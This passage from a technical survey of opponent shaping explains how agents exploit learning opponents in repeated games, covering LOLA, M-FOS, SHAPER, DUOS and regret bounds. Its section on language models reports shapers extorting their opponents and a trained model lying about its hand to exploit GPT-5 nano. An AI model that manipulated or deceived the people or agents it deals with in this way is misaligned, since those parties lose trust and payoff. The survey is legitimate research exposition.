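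There are infinitely many possible estimates, so a computer cannot evaluate each one separately. The agent divides the range of each estimate into intervals and treats all estimates within an interval as the same state. It then uses dynamic programming, which works out the best move in each state from the values of the states that follow. Arslantas and colleagues used 100 intervals per estimate in most tests and 20 when there were two learners.

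The agent can miss the tactic if its intervals are too wide. Suppose the opponent in the tree has a step size of 0.01 and the agent rounds the opponent's estimate to the nearest multiple of 0.2. One preemption lowers the estimate from 4 to 3.96, which the agent rounds back to 4. The agent then acts as if preempting never changes the estimate, and it allows every advance.

Arslantas and colleagues prove a limit on the error that rounding can cause, but it is too loose to be useful at their own settings. With a discount factor of 0.8, two learner moves, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 100 intervals, the limit is about 177, although no strategy can be worth more than 5. The limit also grows without bound as the temperature approaches zero. A greedy opponent changes its behaviour abruptly when its estimates cross, so a small rounding error near that point can have a large effect on the agent's plan.

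The evidence that the method works comes from simulations repeated 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary Q-learners cooperated 95 percent of the time. When the agent planned instead of using Q-learning, cooperation fell to 60 percent because the agent defected while keeping the learner cooperating. The agent's payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205. The next table gives the results for three other games, first with the agent as a Q-learner and then with the agent planning.

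| Game | Agent's payoff | Payoff of each learner |
|---|---|---|
| Two players with opposed interests | 0.447, then 0.534 | −0.447, then −0.534 |
| Three players with shared interests | 0.159, then 0.240 | 0.159, then 0.240 |
| An agent opposed to two learners | −0.147, then −0.081 | 0.147, then 0.081 |

The agent's objective counts payoffs from the first round onward, including whatever the agent gives up to influence the learner. This is stricter than Littman and Stone's test of Bully, which averaged only the last rounds. But a discount factor of 0.8 puts almost 99 percent of the weight on the first 20 rounds, so the agent would reject any tactic that required 29 rounds of lower payoffs.

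### Learners with other rules

The same approach works for any opponent whose learning follows a known rule. Experience-weighted attraction, the model that Camerer and colleagues extended to include teachers, keeps a number called an attraction for each move. These attractions take the place of the Q-learner's estimates in the agent's state. In one version of the model, the player updates the attraction *A* of every move *b* after each round by

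$$A(b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)A(b) + \alpha\,w(b)\,u(b)$$

Here *u*(*b*) is the payoff that move *b* earned or would have earned. The weight *w*(*b*) is 1 for the move the player made and δ, a number between 0 and 1, for the others. If δ is above zero, the player also learns from the payoffs of moves it didn't make.

This changes how long the agent has to preempt. Suppose the opponent in the two-firm example has a step size of 0.1 and a δ of 0.5, and has long advanced without being preempted. Its attraction is 4 for Advance but only 1.5 for Hold back, because it gives half weight to the 3 it could have earned by holding back. The agent now needs ten preemptions instead of three. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tactic is worth 20.5, barely more than the 20 from always allowing.

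The agent may know only that the opponent is one of several types. Suppose the opponent is a Q-learner with a step size of either 0.1 or 0.01, and the agent's discount factor is 0.95. Preempting is worthwhile against the fast learner but not against the slow one, which holds back only after 29 preemptions. The agent can find out which it faces by preempting three times, after which the fast learner will hold back. If the opponent advances again, it is the slow learner, and the agent should stop preempting. A failed test lowers the agent's discounted payoff by about 2.9 and a successful one raises it by about 31.4, so testing is worthwhile if there is at least a 9 percent chance that the opponent learns fast.

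Tesauro's *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* proposed Hyper-Q, an early method that needs no knowledge of the opponent's algorithm. The agent uses recent moves to estimate the opponent's current mixed strategy, meaning how often it plays each move, and treats this estimate as its state. It learns the long-term value of each of its own mixed strategies in that state, accounting for how the opponent tends to respond.

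Tesauro tested Hyper-Q in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where one player wins what the other loses. Even this small game required a table of 105,625 values, one for each pairing of the players' mixed strategies, with 325 per player on a coarse grid. One opponent could see Hyper-Q's current strategy and kept shifting its own to raise its immediate payoff. Hyper-Q kept this opponent cycling between a few strategies and won on average, although either player could have guaranteed itself a payoff of zero by choosing all three moves equally often. Hyper-Q also beat an opponent that learned only from its own payoffs.

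However, the opponent's behaviour doesn't fully reveal its estimates. In the tree, an opponent that doesn't explore advances every time until its estimate falls below 3. For the first two preemptions, a Hyper-Q agent would see no change in the opponent's strategy, even though the opponent was getting closer to switching.

The tactic is hard to find by trial and error because a single preemption doesn't deter the opponent. Suppose the agent normally allows advances and explores by preempting in 5 percent of rounds. Each preemption lowers its payoff by 1, and the opponent advances again in the next round, so preempting appears not to work. The chance that the agent preempts in three given consecutive rounds is 1 in 8,000. Scattered preemptions can also have a cumulative effect, but each advance the agent allows in between undoes some of it. An agent that expects its opponent to learn can search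 for the tactic more directly.

### Following the opponent's next step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for the opponent's next learning step in the agent's own. Each player's strategy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, θ₁ for the agent and θ₂ for the opponent. An ordinary gradient learner changes its parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff, while treating the other player's strategy as fixed.

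A LOLA agent instead assumes that the opponent is about to make such a change:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Here *V*₂ is the opponent's expected payoff, η is its step size, and the symbol ∇ stands for the rates at which a payoff changes with each parameter. The agent wants a high payoff after this change. For a small step, that payoff is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

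The opponent's change depends on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour affects what the opponent finds profitable. Foerster and colleagues substitute the first formula into the second and calculate how the result varies with θ₁, ignoring any effect of θ₁ on the last factor. The agent then moves its parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

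The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, one factor measures how much a change in the opponent's behaviour affects the agent's return, and the other measures how much the agent can influence that change.

The two-firm tree gives these terms simple values. Let *x* be the probability that the agent preempts an advance and *y* the probability that the opponent advances. If the opponent always takes the market when it can, the expected payoffs per round are

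$$V_1 = 4-2y-xy, \qquad V_2 = 3+y-4xy$$

The ordinary gradient for *x* is −*y*, so an agent that ignores the opponent's learning will always reduce its preempting. The LOLA gradient is

$$-y + 4\eta\,(2+x)$$

The second part is always positive, because preempting makes advancing less attractive to the opponent, and the agent prefers the opponent to hold back. Suppose the opponent advances 90 percent of the time and the agent never preempts. The total is then positive if the opponent's step size is above 0.1125. If the opponent's step size is 0.2, for example, the agent starts to preempt more often. Once the agent preempts more than a quarter of advances, the opponent begins to hold back.

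With a step size of 0.1, the LOLA agent never starts preempting, because it looks only one learning step ahead and the immediate loss outweighs the gain from that step. Yet if it preempted every advance, the probability of an advance would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.3 and then 0, and the agent would earn 1.3, 2.2, 3.1 and then 4 per round. After three rounds it would have earned 6.6, compared with 6.2 if it had always allowed advances.

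Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly in repeated matrix games. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection pays −2. Two ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Shaping therefore benefited the learner too, although the LOLA agent gained more. It is impossible to tell from these averages whether the LOLA agent first had to accept a loss.

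In these tests, LOLA had access to the opponent's parameters and could calculate exact payoffs. Foerster and colleagues also developed a version that estimates the opponent's parameters from its moves. Pairs of agents using this version cooperated less reliably in a larger coin-collecting game.

### The learning run as one long episode

An agent that looks further ahead in its opponent's learning can find tactics that LOLA misses. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the entire learning run as a single game, called a meta-game. Each turn of the meta-game is an episode of the original game. The agent chooses a strategy before each episode, and its payoff from the episode is its reward for that turn. The opponent learns from the result before the next episode.

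The agent, called M-FOS, then learns to maximise its total reward over the whole meta-game. It can accept a poor episode if the opponent's response raises later rewards enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover this effect from many complete runs, so M-FOS does not need a formula for the opponent's learning. In Lu and colleagues' matrix games, each run contained 100 updates by the opponent, and M-FOS could see both players' current strategies.

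Suppose the agent in the two-firm example treats 100 rounds against the opponent with a step size of 0.1 as one run. Always preempting earns it almost twice as much as always allowing, and even preempting only every second advance earns 382 instead of 200. An agent that tries random strategies for a whole run at a time is therefore likely to discover early in training that preempting earns more. An agent that varies its behaviour in single rounds might need thousands of rounds to discover this.

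The agent needs many opponents to practise on, because it has to start each run with one that has not yet learned from it. A company with only one real rival could train the agent against a simulation of that rival's pricing program. If the real program learns differently from the simulated one, the agent may preempt too few times or too many.

Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS exploited ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by finding an extortion strategy, which gives the other player a reason to cooperate but leaves the extorter with most of the benefit. To continue the extortion, the agent has to keep cooperating in some rounds, even though defecting would give it a higher immediate reward, so its losses continue, unlike those in the tree.

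M-FOS has one part that plays the game and another that chooses how the first should play, which makes it hard to use in large games. In 2024, Khan and colleagues introduced SHAPER, a simpler version. It combines both parts in a single recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, 2025).

This network needs a record of the current episode to respond to the opponent's latest move. It also needs a record of earlier episodes, which contain clues about how the opponent is learning. Many agents clear their memory after every episode, but SHAPER keeps it until the run ends. In the two-firm example, the memory of the current round would show that the opponent has advanced, and the longer memory would show how the opponent responded to previous preemptions.

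### Rewarding and punishing through advantages

Advantage Alignment, introduced by Duque and colleagues, builds the opponent's interests into the agent's update instead of simulating its learning. An advantage is the difference between the expected payoff after a particular move and the average expected payoff before it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, write the agent's update as

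$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The last factor shifts the agent's parameters to make the move *a*ₜ more likely in the situation *s*ₜ. The bracket sets the size and direction of this shift. An ordinary learner would use only its own advantage *A*¹. Advantage Alignment adds the opponent's advantage *A*², multiplied by the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages and by a weight β.

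The added term favours moves that help the opponent when the agent has done better than expected, and moves that hurt the opponent when the agent has done worse. The method assumes that the opponent chooses moves by a softmax rule, so that it becomes more likely to repeat moves that lead to higher payoffs. During training, the agent needs to know or estimate the opponent's advantages, which depend on the opponent's payoffs.

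One can apply the formula to a single round of the two-firm tree, with γ set to 1. Suppose the opponent advances half the time and then takes if it can, and the agent preempts half the time. The agent expects 2.75 before the opponent moves and 1.5 after an advance, so the advance gives it an advantage of −1.25. Preempting then has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and −2 for the opponent. The bracket is

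$$-0.5+\beta\,(-2)(-1.25) = -0.5+2.5\beta$$

The agent learns to preempt more often if β is above 0.2. If the opponent advances 90 percent of the time, the agent already expects an advance and its advantage is only −0.25, so it learns to preempt only if β is above 1. Against an opponent that always advances, the extra term is zero and the agent learns to allow. The method can therefore strengthen a punishment for occasional bad behaviour, but in this example it would not start the tactic against an opponent that always advances, where teaching is most needed.

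### Shaping between language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. Garcia Segura and colleagues developed ShapeLLM, which puts both kinds of memory into a language model's prompt as text. The prompt contains the latest pair of moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, and made each move by producing a single word or letter.

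The games were repeated matrix games with simultaneous moves, so they do not test whether a model would find a preemptive move in a sequential game. The opponent updated its parameters after every 20-round episode, treating the other player as part of its environment. The shaper updated only after five episodes and learned from its total payoff across all five. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

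| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. The bonus in the last game doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. In the last two games, shaping also raised the opponent's payoff considerably.

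The result in chicken most resembles the tactic in the tree. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved. If both players go straight, each gets −5, while a player that swerves when the other goes straight gets 1. In a collision, the shaper therefore gets 6 less than it would have got by swerving. Once the opponent learns to swerve, the shaper gets 3 per round, which is 2 more than it would get by giving way, so three such rounds make up for one collision. The opponent ends up with about 1, the most it can get against a player that always goes straight.

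In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper kept cooperating at a fairly steady rate for a while, then gradually cooperated less. Each time it cooperated, it received 1 less than it would have by defecting. The opponent's final payoff of 0.10 suggests that its learning was incomplete, because it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. An opponent that kept exploring and learning effectively would probably discover this, so the shaper's payoff of 3.96 may not last.

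Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the shaper succeeded only because it had more information. They gave an ordinary learner the counts of earlier outcomes from the current episode only. In chicken, the counts seemed to help at first, with the learner earning 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. But when they changed the labels for the opponent's moves, which made the opponent less inclined to swerve at the start, the better-informed learner always lost, earning 1.00. ShapeLLM earned at least 2.99 against opponents that initially swerved about half the time or more, and 2.95 against those that initially swerved about a quarter of the time.

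Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment to try to make language models cooperate without letting others exploit them. They trained the models in ten-round games against current and earlier versions of themselves. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, and in another both players claimed shares of several items at the same time.

In the third game, Trust-and-Split, each player receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players take turns sending one message each, then claim coins simultaneously. They can earn the most together by telling the truth and giving the coins to whoever values them more. Neither player can end the round early, so the game has no equivalent of Preempt.

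Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three games. Models trained with Advantage Alignment learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the sharing game without messages, they earned about 86 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. Their strategy there resembled a grim trigger, in which a single act of greed can lead to lasting retaliation.

In the most relevant test, Piche and colleagues fixed the strategy of an Advantage Alignment model and trained a new model against it in Trust-and-Split. The new model learned to cooperate because the fixed model retaliated against greed, and both received high payoffs. The fixed model was now teaching by sticking to one strategy, like Littman and Stone's Godfather, rather than shaping its opponent through a learning rule. Piche and colleagues used only the six of their eight trained models that had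 learned to cooperate best, so the test does not show how reliably training produces a good teacher.

The fixed model's temporary losses also differ from those of an agent that preempts. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat loses by cooperating in the first round with a player that defects. If that player defects again, retaliating raises tit-for-tat's payoff from 0 to 1. Greed also raises a player's payoff within the round in the other two games. But an agent that preempts in the tree lowers its payoff by 1 each time it punishes the opponent.

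In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a model against GPT-5 nano, a commercial model, in Trust-and-Split. After about 150 training steps, the trained model began to earn more at GPT-5 nano's expense, sometimes by lying about its hand. GPT-5 nano's parameters did not change during the experiment, so the trained model was exploiting fixed weaknesses rather than manipulating a learner. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

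### A learning rule discovered by training

LOLA and Advantage Alignment use update rules that researchers designed. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to produce the rule. In their method, DUOS, a small network plays the game and a second network updates the first after each match. The second network receives the moves, the agent's own payoffs and what the agent would earn from each outcome. It does not receive the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning algorithm.

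Lee and colleagues trained the second network over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches to maximise the agent's average payoff at several stages of a lifetime. In 40 percent of the initial training, the opponent was an ordinary gradient learner, and in another 40 percent it was a copy of the agent. The remaining opponents almost always made the same move. Later, they added opponents they had trained to exploit DUOS. For the tests, they froze the second network and gave the first a new random strategy. The agent then had 50 matches of 20 rounds to adapt to its opponent.

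In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both DUOS and an ordinary learner began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 percent. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection; when only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The final cooperation rates therefore imply that DUOS earned about 4.4 per round and the learner about 0.6. As with ShapeLLM, the learner got less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. DUOS was still giving up some payoff at the end, in the rounds where it cooperated.

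Lee and colleagues then tested whether DUOS's final strategy alone could explain the result. When they repeated the matches with DUOS fixed on that strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. DUOS therefore had to change its behaviour as the opponent learned, first making cooperation attractive and then exploiting it. In the two-firm tree, by contrast, a fixed plan to preempt is enough.

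DUOS also used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma to play chicken, averaging 1.52 per round across its opponents. SHAPER and M-FOS both went straight, and DUOS did not give way, so it mostly collided with them and scored 0. It would have scored 1 by giving way. In a tournament without SHAPER, the transferred rule scored 1.81, while a rule that Lee and colleagues trained on chicken itself scored 2.11.

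DUOS had the highest average score across five games among the four methods that played all of them. Lee and colleagues left out Advantage Alignment because their version failed a check against its published results. In the Coin Game, one of the five, two players move simultaneously around a small grid and can collect coins at each other's expense. Here the rule could weaken, reverse or preserve an ordinary learning step, but not strengthen it. After training, the rule left the step almost unchanged, so DUOS learned like an ordinary learner, and it lost to both SHAPER and M-FOS.

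## How much the agent can gain from different learners

Shaping methods show what an agent can gain from particular opponents. Theorists have also worked out the most any agent could gain from whole classes of learners. They usually compare this maximum with the Stackelberg value, which is 4 per round for the agent in the two-firm example.

### Commitment against a no-regret learner

Regret compares a learner's earnings with those of its best fixed strategy. If the agent plays *a*ₜ and the opponent plays *b*ₜ in round *t*, the opponent's regret after *T* rounds is

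$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_2(a_t,b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_2(a_t,b_t)$$

where *u*₂ is the opponent's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the agent does.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the standard no-regret algorithms. In exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge, the learner records what each of its strategies would have earned so far and plays those with higher totals more often. If it has *k* strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and *h*, a suitable learning rate keeps its expected regret over *T* rounds below 2*h*√(*T* ln *k*). Hartline shows that the learner has to randomise, because an adversary can make any deterministic learner regret its choices by always giving a payoff of 0 to the strategy it is about to pick.

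The greedy Q-learner in the earlier examples therefore has no such guarantee, and it can keep holding back long after the agent has dropped its threat.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an agent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The agent commits to a strategy that makes its desired response better for the learner than every alternative by some margin. Each time the learner responds differently, its regret grows by at least that margin on average, so a no-regret learner can do this in only a small fraction of the rounds of a long game.

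Suppose the agent in the two-firm example commits to preempting a fraction *q* of advances, with *q* above the threshold of one quarter. Each advance then earns the opponent on average 4*q* − 1 less than holding back. If its total regret is at most *R*, it can advance at most *R*/(4*q* − 1) times. Each advance leaves the agent with 2 − *q* instead of 4, so the agent's total falls short of 4 per round by at most

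$$\frac{2+q}{4q-1}\,R$$

The table applies this to an opponent that uses exponential weights and knows what each of its three reduced strategies would have earned in every round.

| Share of advances the agent preempts | Opponent's payoff from advancing | Agent's guaranteed average, 10,000 rounds | Agent's guaranteed average, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 2.96 | none from this bound | 3.53 |
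| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.04 | 3.90 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.92 | 3.99 |

Preempting slightly more than a quarter of advances is enough to deter the opponent in the long run, but it gives the opponent little reason to learn quickly. Always preempting gives the agent the best guarantee. Once the opponent has adapted, threatening to preempt less often would not increase the agent's payoff, unlike in the Stackelberg matrix game.

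Deng and colleagues assume that the learner has no weakly dominated strategies, which rules out games in which a learner could forever choose a tied response that is bad for the agent. The two-firm tree violates this assumption, because Advance then Leave is never better than Advance then Take and ties with it when the agent preempts. Such ties are common in trees, since plans that differ only at unreached nodes give the same payoffs. The argument still works in the two-firm tree because holding back is strictly better than either kind of advance when the agent preempts.

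### Gains above the Stackelberg value

An agent that changes its strategy over time can sometimes earn more than it could by committing to one. The two-firm tree can't illustrate this because 4 is already the agent's highest payoff, so we use an example from Deng and colleagues instead. In it, the players move at the same time. The agent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
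|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0.1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) |

The agent aims to play Bottom while the opponent plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the opponent's best response is Mid, and the agent gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the opponent plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

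Deng and colleagues show that the agent can do better against a mean-based learner, which favours strategies with high total payoffs so far. In a game of *T* rounds, if a strategy's total trails another's by more than ρ*T*, the learner plays the trailing strategy with probability at most ρ, where ρ becomes negligible in long games. Exponential weights fits this definition, as does follow the perturbed leader, which adds random amounts to the totals and picks the highest. A Q-learner with a fixed step size does not fit, because it gives old payoffs less and less weight.

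Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the opponent always plays the column with the highest total so far. The agent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff per round | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

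The agent earns 900, or 0.9 per round. In the first half, it plays Top, which makes Mid accumulate losses. Mid is the opponent's best response throughout the second half, but takes all 500 rounds to make up for those losses. Meanwhile, Left's small lead disappears and the opponent switches to Right.

A randomising learner follows this path less exactly. In Deng and colleagues' version, the payoff of 0.1 is the square root of ρ, so ρ is 0.01. Their bounds guarantee the agent about 0.47 per round over 1,000 rounds, and this guarantee approaches 1 as ρ shrinks. The same plan works against every mean-based learner, so the agent does not need to know which mean-based algorithm the learner uses.

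More generally, Deng and colleagues describe the agent's problem as choosing a path through the space of the opponent's totals. This space has one region for each strategy, in which that strategy has the highest total and the opponent plays it. If the agent spends a fraction *t*ᵢ of the game playing αᵢ in a region where the opponent plays *b*ᵢ, its average payoff is

$$\sum_i t_i\,u_1(\alpha_i,b_i)$$

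Only where the agent enters and leaves a region matters, not its order of play within the region. The path in the example has three steps, one for each row of the table above. The totals play the same role as the Q-learner's estimates in the Bellman equation for the two-firm example.

The agent cannot get this extra gain in every game. Deng and colleagues prove that the agent can get only about its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in games where the learner has only two strategies.

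### Protection from low swap regret

The opponent in the 1,000-round example earns 0 in total. It would also have earned 0 by always playing Mid or always playing Right, so it has no regret, even though the agent exploited it. Its mistake shows only in the 450 rounds when it played Right. The agent played Bottom in all of those rounds, where Mid would have earned the opponent 1 each time.

Swap regret measures mistakes of this kind. It is the most that the learner could have gained by replacing each strategy it used with another:

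$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_2(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u_2(a_t,b_t)\big]$$

The function π maps each strategy to its replacement. In the example, the best π replaces Right with Mid and keeps Left unchanged, so the opponent's swap regret is 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that an agent cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run if the learner keeps its swap regret low. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's strategy. Let α be the agent's average strategy in the rounds where the learner played *b*. If *b* is not a best response to α, the learner could have gained by replacing it in those rounds, so a learner with low swap regret can spend only a small share of the game in such groups. In every other group, *b* is a best response to α. The agent could then have committed to α and had the learner answer with *b*, so its average payoff in that group is at most its Stackelberg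 value. Its average payoff across all such groups is therefore also at most that value.

This also explains the result for learners with two strategies. Such a learner can make only three changes: play one strategy throughout, play the other throughout, or swap the two. The gain from swapping them is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so low regret implies low swap regret.

The agent can still get the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret by committing to a strategy. Such a learner also has low regret, because one permitted π replaces every strategy with the same fixed one. In the two-firm example, it still learns to hold back if the agent always preempts.

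*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithm as non-manipulable if no agent, whatever its payoffs, can earn more than its Stackelberg value against it. This sense of manipulation is narrower than the one in earlier sections, because an agent's preemptive moves can still teach a non-manipulable opponent to hold back.

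For games in which each player picks one move from a list, earlier work showed that an algorithm is non-manipulable exactly when it has low swap regret. Learners can achieve low swap regret efficiently, and Hartline describes a general method by Blum and Mansour for converting a no-regret algorithm into one that does so. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also note that for any algorithm that can incur high swap regret, there is some agent against which the learner would earn more with a low-swap-regret algorithm.

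### Competing definitions in game trees

Swap regret is harder to define in a game tree. Suppose the agent's opening move makes the market visibly quiet or busy, and the opponent then decides whether to advance. An opponent that advances half the time in each case might be mixing between always advancing and never advancing, or between advancing only in quiet markets and advancing only in busy ones. Its behaviour is the same either way, but replacing one of these plans with another changes the two mixtures differently. The opponent's swap regret therefore depends on how one divides its behaviour into plans.

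Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare several ways of handling this. The table lists them from the smallest measure of regret to the largest.

| Measure | Treatment of mixed behaviour | Protection and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear swap regret | Allows only replacements that are linear functions of the behaviour itself | Learners can minimise it efficiently, but some agents may still exceed their Stackelberg value |
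| Profile swap regret | Breaks up the average record of both players' behaviour | Learners can minimise it efficiently, and low regret is equivalent to being non-manipulable |
| Polytope swap regret | Breaks up the learner's behaviour in each round in the way most favourable to it | Low regret protects the learner in every game |
| Normal-form swap regret | Makes the learner specify a mixture of complete plans | Low regret protects the learner, but learning in a large tree can take exponentially many rounds |

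In the two-firm tree, the opponent has only three reduced strategies, and each way of behaving corresponds to exactly one mixture of them, so all four measures are equal. They can differ when the opponent makes separate decisions after different moves by the agent.

Profile swap regret, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduce, starts from the average record of play

$$\phi=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t\otimes y_t$$

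Here *x*ₜ is the learner's behaviour in round *t* and *y*ₜ is the agent's. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every component of one by every component of the other, so φ records how often the players' choices occurred together. One then writes φ as a weighted average of situations, in each of which the learner plays a fixed *x*₍ₖ₎ against a fixed *y*₍ₖ₎. The profile swap regret is

$$T\cdot\min\sum_k \lambda_k\Big[\max_{x}u_2(x,y_{(k)})-u_2(x_{(k)},y_{(k)})\Big]$$

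where λₖ is the weight of a situation and the bracket is what the learner loses there by not best responding. The minimum is over all ways of writing φ as such an average. The regret is zero if at least one of them has the learner best responding in every situation.

The record of the 1,000-round example can be divided into two situations. In the first, with weight 0.55, the opponent plays Left against a mixture of ten parts Top to one part Bottom. In the second, with weight 0.45, it plays Right against Bottom. Left is a best response in the first situation, but Right earns 1 less per round than Mid in the second, so the regret is 1,000 × 0.45 × 1 = 450, the same as ordinary swap regret.

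Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that an algorithm is non-manipulable if and only if it has low profile swap regret. Their proof considers the algorithm's menu, which is the set of all average records that an agent could bring about against it. To prove sufficiency, they use the fact that a record with no profile swap regret is an average of situations in which the learner best responds. The agent's payoff in each of these situations is at most the Stackelberg value, so its average payoff is too.

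An algorithm is manipulable if its menu contains a record outside the set of records with no profile swap regret. This set is convex, so a flat surface can separate it from the outside record. The direction of that surface defines payoffs for an agent that values the outside record above everything in the set, and an agent with those payoffs could earn more than its Stackelberg value. This proves only that such an agent exists. An opponent with high profile swap regret may never meet one, and in the two-firm tree no algorithm could give the agent more than 4.

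Computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this even for games in which each player has private information and moves only once. A fast way to compute this regret would also make it possible to compute the agent's Stackelberg value quickly, which earlier work had shown to be hard in these games.

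A learner can nevertheless keep its profile swap regret low without computing it. Whatever the agent plays, the learner has a best response, and a round in which it plays that response produces a record with no regret. A theorem by David Blackwell then implies that the learner can steer its average record towards the set of records with no regret, even though it must choose its behaviour before seeing the agent's. The usual method requires testing whether a record is in this set, which is the hard problem. The algorithm by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues instead starts with conditions that may be too strict. In each round, it either finds behaviour that satisfies the current condition or discovers that the agent could make the condition impossible to satisfy, in which case it discards the condition and tries again.

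With this algorithm, the agent's total gain above its Stackelberg value over *T* rounds grows at most in proportion to √*T*, so its extra gain per round shrinks towards zero. The running time per round grows only polynomially with *T* and the size of the players' strategy descriptions.

This protection requires more information than a learner in a game tree usually has. The algorithm must observe the agent's full strategy after each round, including what the agent would have done at nodes that play did not reach. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also consider learners that know what each of their own strategies would have earned but not what the agent did. To be safe in every game, such a learner must meet the stricter requirement of low polytope swap regret. A Q-learner knows even less, because it sees only the payoff from the path it took.

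### When the agent does not know the opponent's payoffs

Deng and colleagues' guarantee of the Stackelberg value assumes that the agent knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that an agent without this knowledge cannot always achieve that value. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the agent uses, some no-regret learner makes the agent fall short of its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the games.

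In a variant of the two-firm example, the agent does not know whether the opponent gets 0 or 3.5 when the agent preempts. If the opponent gets 0, the agent should preempt every advance. If the opponent gets 3.5, preempting cannot deter it, so the agent should allow every advance and earn 2.

Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, and the agent plans to preempt 1,000 times and then give up if the opponent is still advancing. An opponent that gets 0 from preemption can advance in every round. It earns 4 in each of the other 9,000 rounds, or 36,000 in total. Always holding back would have earned it 30,000, so it has no regret. The agent earns only 19,000, less than half of what it could get from an opponent that had learned to hold back.

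The agent cannot tell an opponent that gets 3.5 from one that gets 0 by watching, because both advance every time. If the agent never gives up, it earns 10,000 instead of 20,000 against the opponent that gets 3.5. To make sure that the opponent that gets 0 cannot hold out, the agent has to preempt a substantial share of all rounds, and it loses just as large a share if the opponent turns out to get 3.5.

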